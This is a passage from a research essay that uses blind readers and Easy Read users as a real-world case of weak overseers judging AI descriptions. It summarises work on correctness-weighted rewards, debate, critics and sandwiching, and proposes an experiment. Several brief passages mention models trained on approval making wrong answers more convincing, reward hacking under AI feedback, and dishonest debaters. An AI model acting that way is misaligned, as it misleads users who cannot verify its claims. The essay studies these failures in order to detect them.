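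But the sighted raters supplied the preferences used in training by deciding which sentence was best. The blind teachers only assessed the results, so the models could still have learned to keep what sighted people value. For pairs from different models, Kang and colleagues also averaged the four ratings, so a description that scored 2 for accuracy and 5 on the other three ratings would average 4.25 and beat one that scored 4 on all of them.

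In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025), six blind or low-vision participants judged walking directions before the researchers settled on their criteria. The participants wanted a brief overview followed by details, with distances in metres or steps instead of vague warnings to watch out for cars. Twenty-five sighted people then scored a larger set of directions.

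Blind participants had rated how afraid a description would make them, which sighted people could not judge for them. The researchers replaced this criterion with checks for visible hazards and invented content. These checks are useful, but accurate directions can still frighten someone who has to follow them across a road.

*MCM-DPO* (Fu, 2025) trained models to write alt text using 18,000 preference pairs drawn from Twitter and Pinterest. Learning from pairs does not require a perfect description of each image, since the model only has to learn which of two descriptions is better. But if the people or programs choosing between the descriptions cannot recognise an error, the model will still learn to repeat it.

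### Putting correctness first

A training score can prevent good style from making up for a false answer. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, did this for questions about videos filmed by blind people:

reward = 2*C* + *S*/5.

*C* is 1 if the answer agrees with an approved reference answer and 0 otherwise. *S* is a score from 0 to 5 for qualities such as clear directions, safety and brevity, based on the earlier study of walking directions. A correct answer therefore earns 2 to 3 points and a wrong one at most 1.

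The best of the three models tested was 67.0% accurate, compared with 62.9% for a version trained in a more standard way, and its answers were about 38% shorter on average. Reinforcement learning with this reward contributed only 0.9 percentage points of the gain, and most of the rest came from changes to the instructions. Four people checked the reference answers against the videos, but an AI model scored the models' answers in both training and testing. The higher usefulness scores therefore do not show that blind people would find the answers more useful.

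The formula also treats correctness as all or nothing. If an answer gives the right expiry date but adds an invented storage instruction, it may still count as correct. The invented instruction can then lower the score by at most 1 point out of 3, however dangerous it is. A safer version would award points for style only if every high-stakes claim were true.

### Debate

Another approach is to help raters judge better. In *debate*, two AI models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. This should help the judge if false claims are easier to expose than to defend.

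Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In their experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified the digit more accurately when debaters chose which pixels to reveal. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used judges who could not read the passage a question was about, while the debaters could read it and quote from it. Debate worked better than *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer.

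These judges received pieces of the real source. If one model labels a digit a 6 and another labels it an 8, a totally blind reader receives only two claims about the source. Pointing to the digit would help a sighted volunteer, but not this reader.

Debate between models suits simplified text better than alt text. One model could argue that a simplified leaflet has left out a condition, and quote the words "in writing" from the original as evidence. Software can confirm that the original contains those words, so an invented quotation would be caught. The reader would still need to understand why the words matter, and a genuine quotation could still be misleading.

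*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) put the judge in a position closer to that of a blind reader. Two vision-language models that had given different answers about an image argued before a language model that could not see it and had only their descriptions and arguments to go on. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions where the models disagreed, averaged across three test collections.

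| Model | With debate | With consultancy | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 60.5% | 59.9% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 58.6% | 55.3% | 45.2% |
| Molmo-D | 58.7% | 51.7% | 37.7% |
| Molmo-O | 59.3% | 46.5% | 30.7% |

Debate brought the largest improvement with the weakest model. For Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest model, debate was hardly better than consultancy. In consultancy, most of the models convinced the judge much more often than they were right.

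Adhikari and Lapata also used the judge's reasoning to train an older model, LLaVA-1.5, and its average accuracy rose from 45.3% to 52.1%. Training on reasoning from consultancy instead lowered accuracy to 43.4%. A judge who cannot see the image can therefore provide a useful training signal, but its quality depends on how the judge gets information.

The researchers warn that an eloquent model can still win a debate with an invented description. The models also debated only when they disagreed, so an error they shared would never reach the judge. A text-only model is also a poor substitute for a blind person, who may be holding the object and know what they bought.

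Experiments with human judges are more encouraging than those with AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. Guessing would have given 50%, and many people still chose the false statement after reading a debate. In one setup with AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could have been due to chance.

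Debate may be more valuable during training, when it gives a model an opponent with an incentive to expose its errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, debate prevented the collapse in accuracy that occurred with ordinary AI feedback. Accuracy still levelled off below what training on known answers might achieve, and the experiment does not show whether the benefit extends to tasks whose answers cannot be checked.

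### Critique

A critic model lists possible flaws in an output, which can be simpler than running a debate. Saunders and colleagues (2022) studied this with summaries, which are similar to simplified documents. Model-written critiques helped people find flaws, although the critiques can also describe flaws that don't exist. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own outputs were harder to criticise.

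A reviewer who has the original document can use a critique to check a specific point quickly instead of searching for errors. For example, if the critique is "The leaflet does not say that the tenant must write", the reviewer knows what to look for. A blind reader who hears that a medicine's "strength may be wrong" cannot check this directly, but can take another photo or call a pharmacist.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps an AI judge assess computer programs and logic puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judge's performance for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that balances correct and incorrect answers. A single critique provided most of the benefit.

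In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to treat its objections as testimony instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. If the pattern does hold generally, critics should help sighted reviewers more than blind readers working alone, because sighted reviewers can check an objection against the photo.

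### Sandwiching

In a *sandwiching* experiment, non-experts try to supervise a model that is better at a task than they are but worse than experts. The experts then judge how well the non-experts did. In one such experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people who answered difficult multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot did better than either they or the chatbot did alone.

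For AI-generated alt text, the intended reader takes the place of the non-expert and the reviewer that of the expert:

1. A blind reader judges each claim in a description without help.
2. The reader judges claims in other descriptions with an aid, such as a critic or a second photo.
3. A reviewer compares every claim with the image and calculates the reader's detection rate and false alarms.

Chen and colleagues came close to this in their test of nine descriptions, in which blind people flagged claims and researchers then checked the flags. To complete the test, they would also have needed to count the errors that nobody flagged.

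For Easy Read, a tester with an intellectual disability would judge whether a leaflet keeps the important facts, and a reviewer would score those judgements against the original. Testers are better judges of whether a sentence is clear, so the experiment needs separate expert standards for fidelity and clarity.

### How good is the analogy?

AI safety researchers often have to create an overseer who knows too little, for instance by hiding a passage from the rater or choosing an obscure topic. Blind readers and people who need simplified text already supervise AI output that they cannot fully check, and errors can affect their health, money or housing. Researchers can also check a photo's description in minutes by looking at the photo, whereas experts might need months to judge a new scientific theory.

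Blind readers mainly lack information, but people with intellectual disabilities may struggle to use a source they already have, which is closer to the problem of judging a superhuman model's work. Elasky and colleagues report that debate's advantage shrank in earlier experiments when judges could read the passage themselves. Success with blind readers would therefore be weak evidence that debate can help people supervise work they cannot understand.

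The strongest reason to doubt the analogy is that competent checkers exist. If a sighted reviewer can settle a question in two minutes, an hour of debate between models is a poor use of a disabled person's time. For published leaflets, it may be better to pay reviewers. The analogy is stronger for on-demand descriptions, because nobody can review them all in time.

Most errors in descriptions and simplifications also do not appear to be strategic. A model misreads a blurred digit because it is blurred, and would make the same mistake if nobody were rating it. Debate is meant to work even against a model that argues dishonestly, so success at catching ordinary misreadings is weak evidence that it would catch deliberate deception.

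The difference is smaller if developers train models on users' approval. Wen and colleagues did not ask their models to mislead anyone, but training still made wrong answers more convincing. Wrong image descriptions could become more convincing in the same way, without any planned deception. Researchers could test whether this happens.

### An experiment

Researchers could start with one vision-language model and several thousand photos that blind people have agreed to share, including blurred and badly framed ones. They would train four copies of the model, each on a different set of judgements about the same descriptions.

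| Who judges the training descriptions | Expected result if the analogy holds |
|---|---|
| Blind raters alone | Approval rises, and the remaining errors become harder to detect |
| Sighted reviewers alone | Errors fall, but blind readers find the descriptions less useful |
| Reviewers reject false descriptions, then blind raters rank the rest | Errors fall and usefulness rises |
| Blind raters with a critic | Errors fall, but less than with reviewers |

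New blind participants would then judge descriptions from the original model and all four copies, without knowing which model wrote each one. Reviewers would check every claim against the photos and look for harmful omissions. The detection rate would be the most important measure, because approval could rise even if the descriptions had not improved.

The researchers would need about 390 false claims from each model to have an 80% chance of finding a fall in the detection rate from 49% to 39%. If one description in five contained a false claim, that would take about 1,950 descriptions per model. These figures assume independent judgements, but each participant would judge many descriptions, so the researchers would need more in practice.

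If the detection rate stayed the same after training on blind raters' judgements, the case would be less useful for studying models that learn to mislead, but still useful for testing critics and other aids. If the rate fell, developers would have a good reason not to train on blind users' approval without sighted checks.

A parallel experiment could use housing leaflets. Testers with intellectual disabilities would choose the clearer of two simplifications, and reviewers would check whether training a model on those choices made it omit deadlines and conditions. Researchers should pay participants in both experiments, use documents and products that nobody will rely on, and tell participants afterwards which statements were false.
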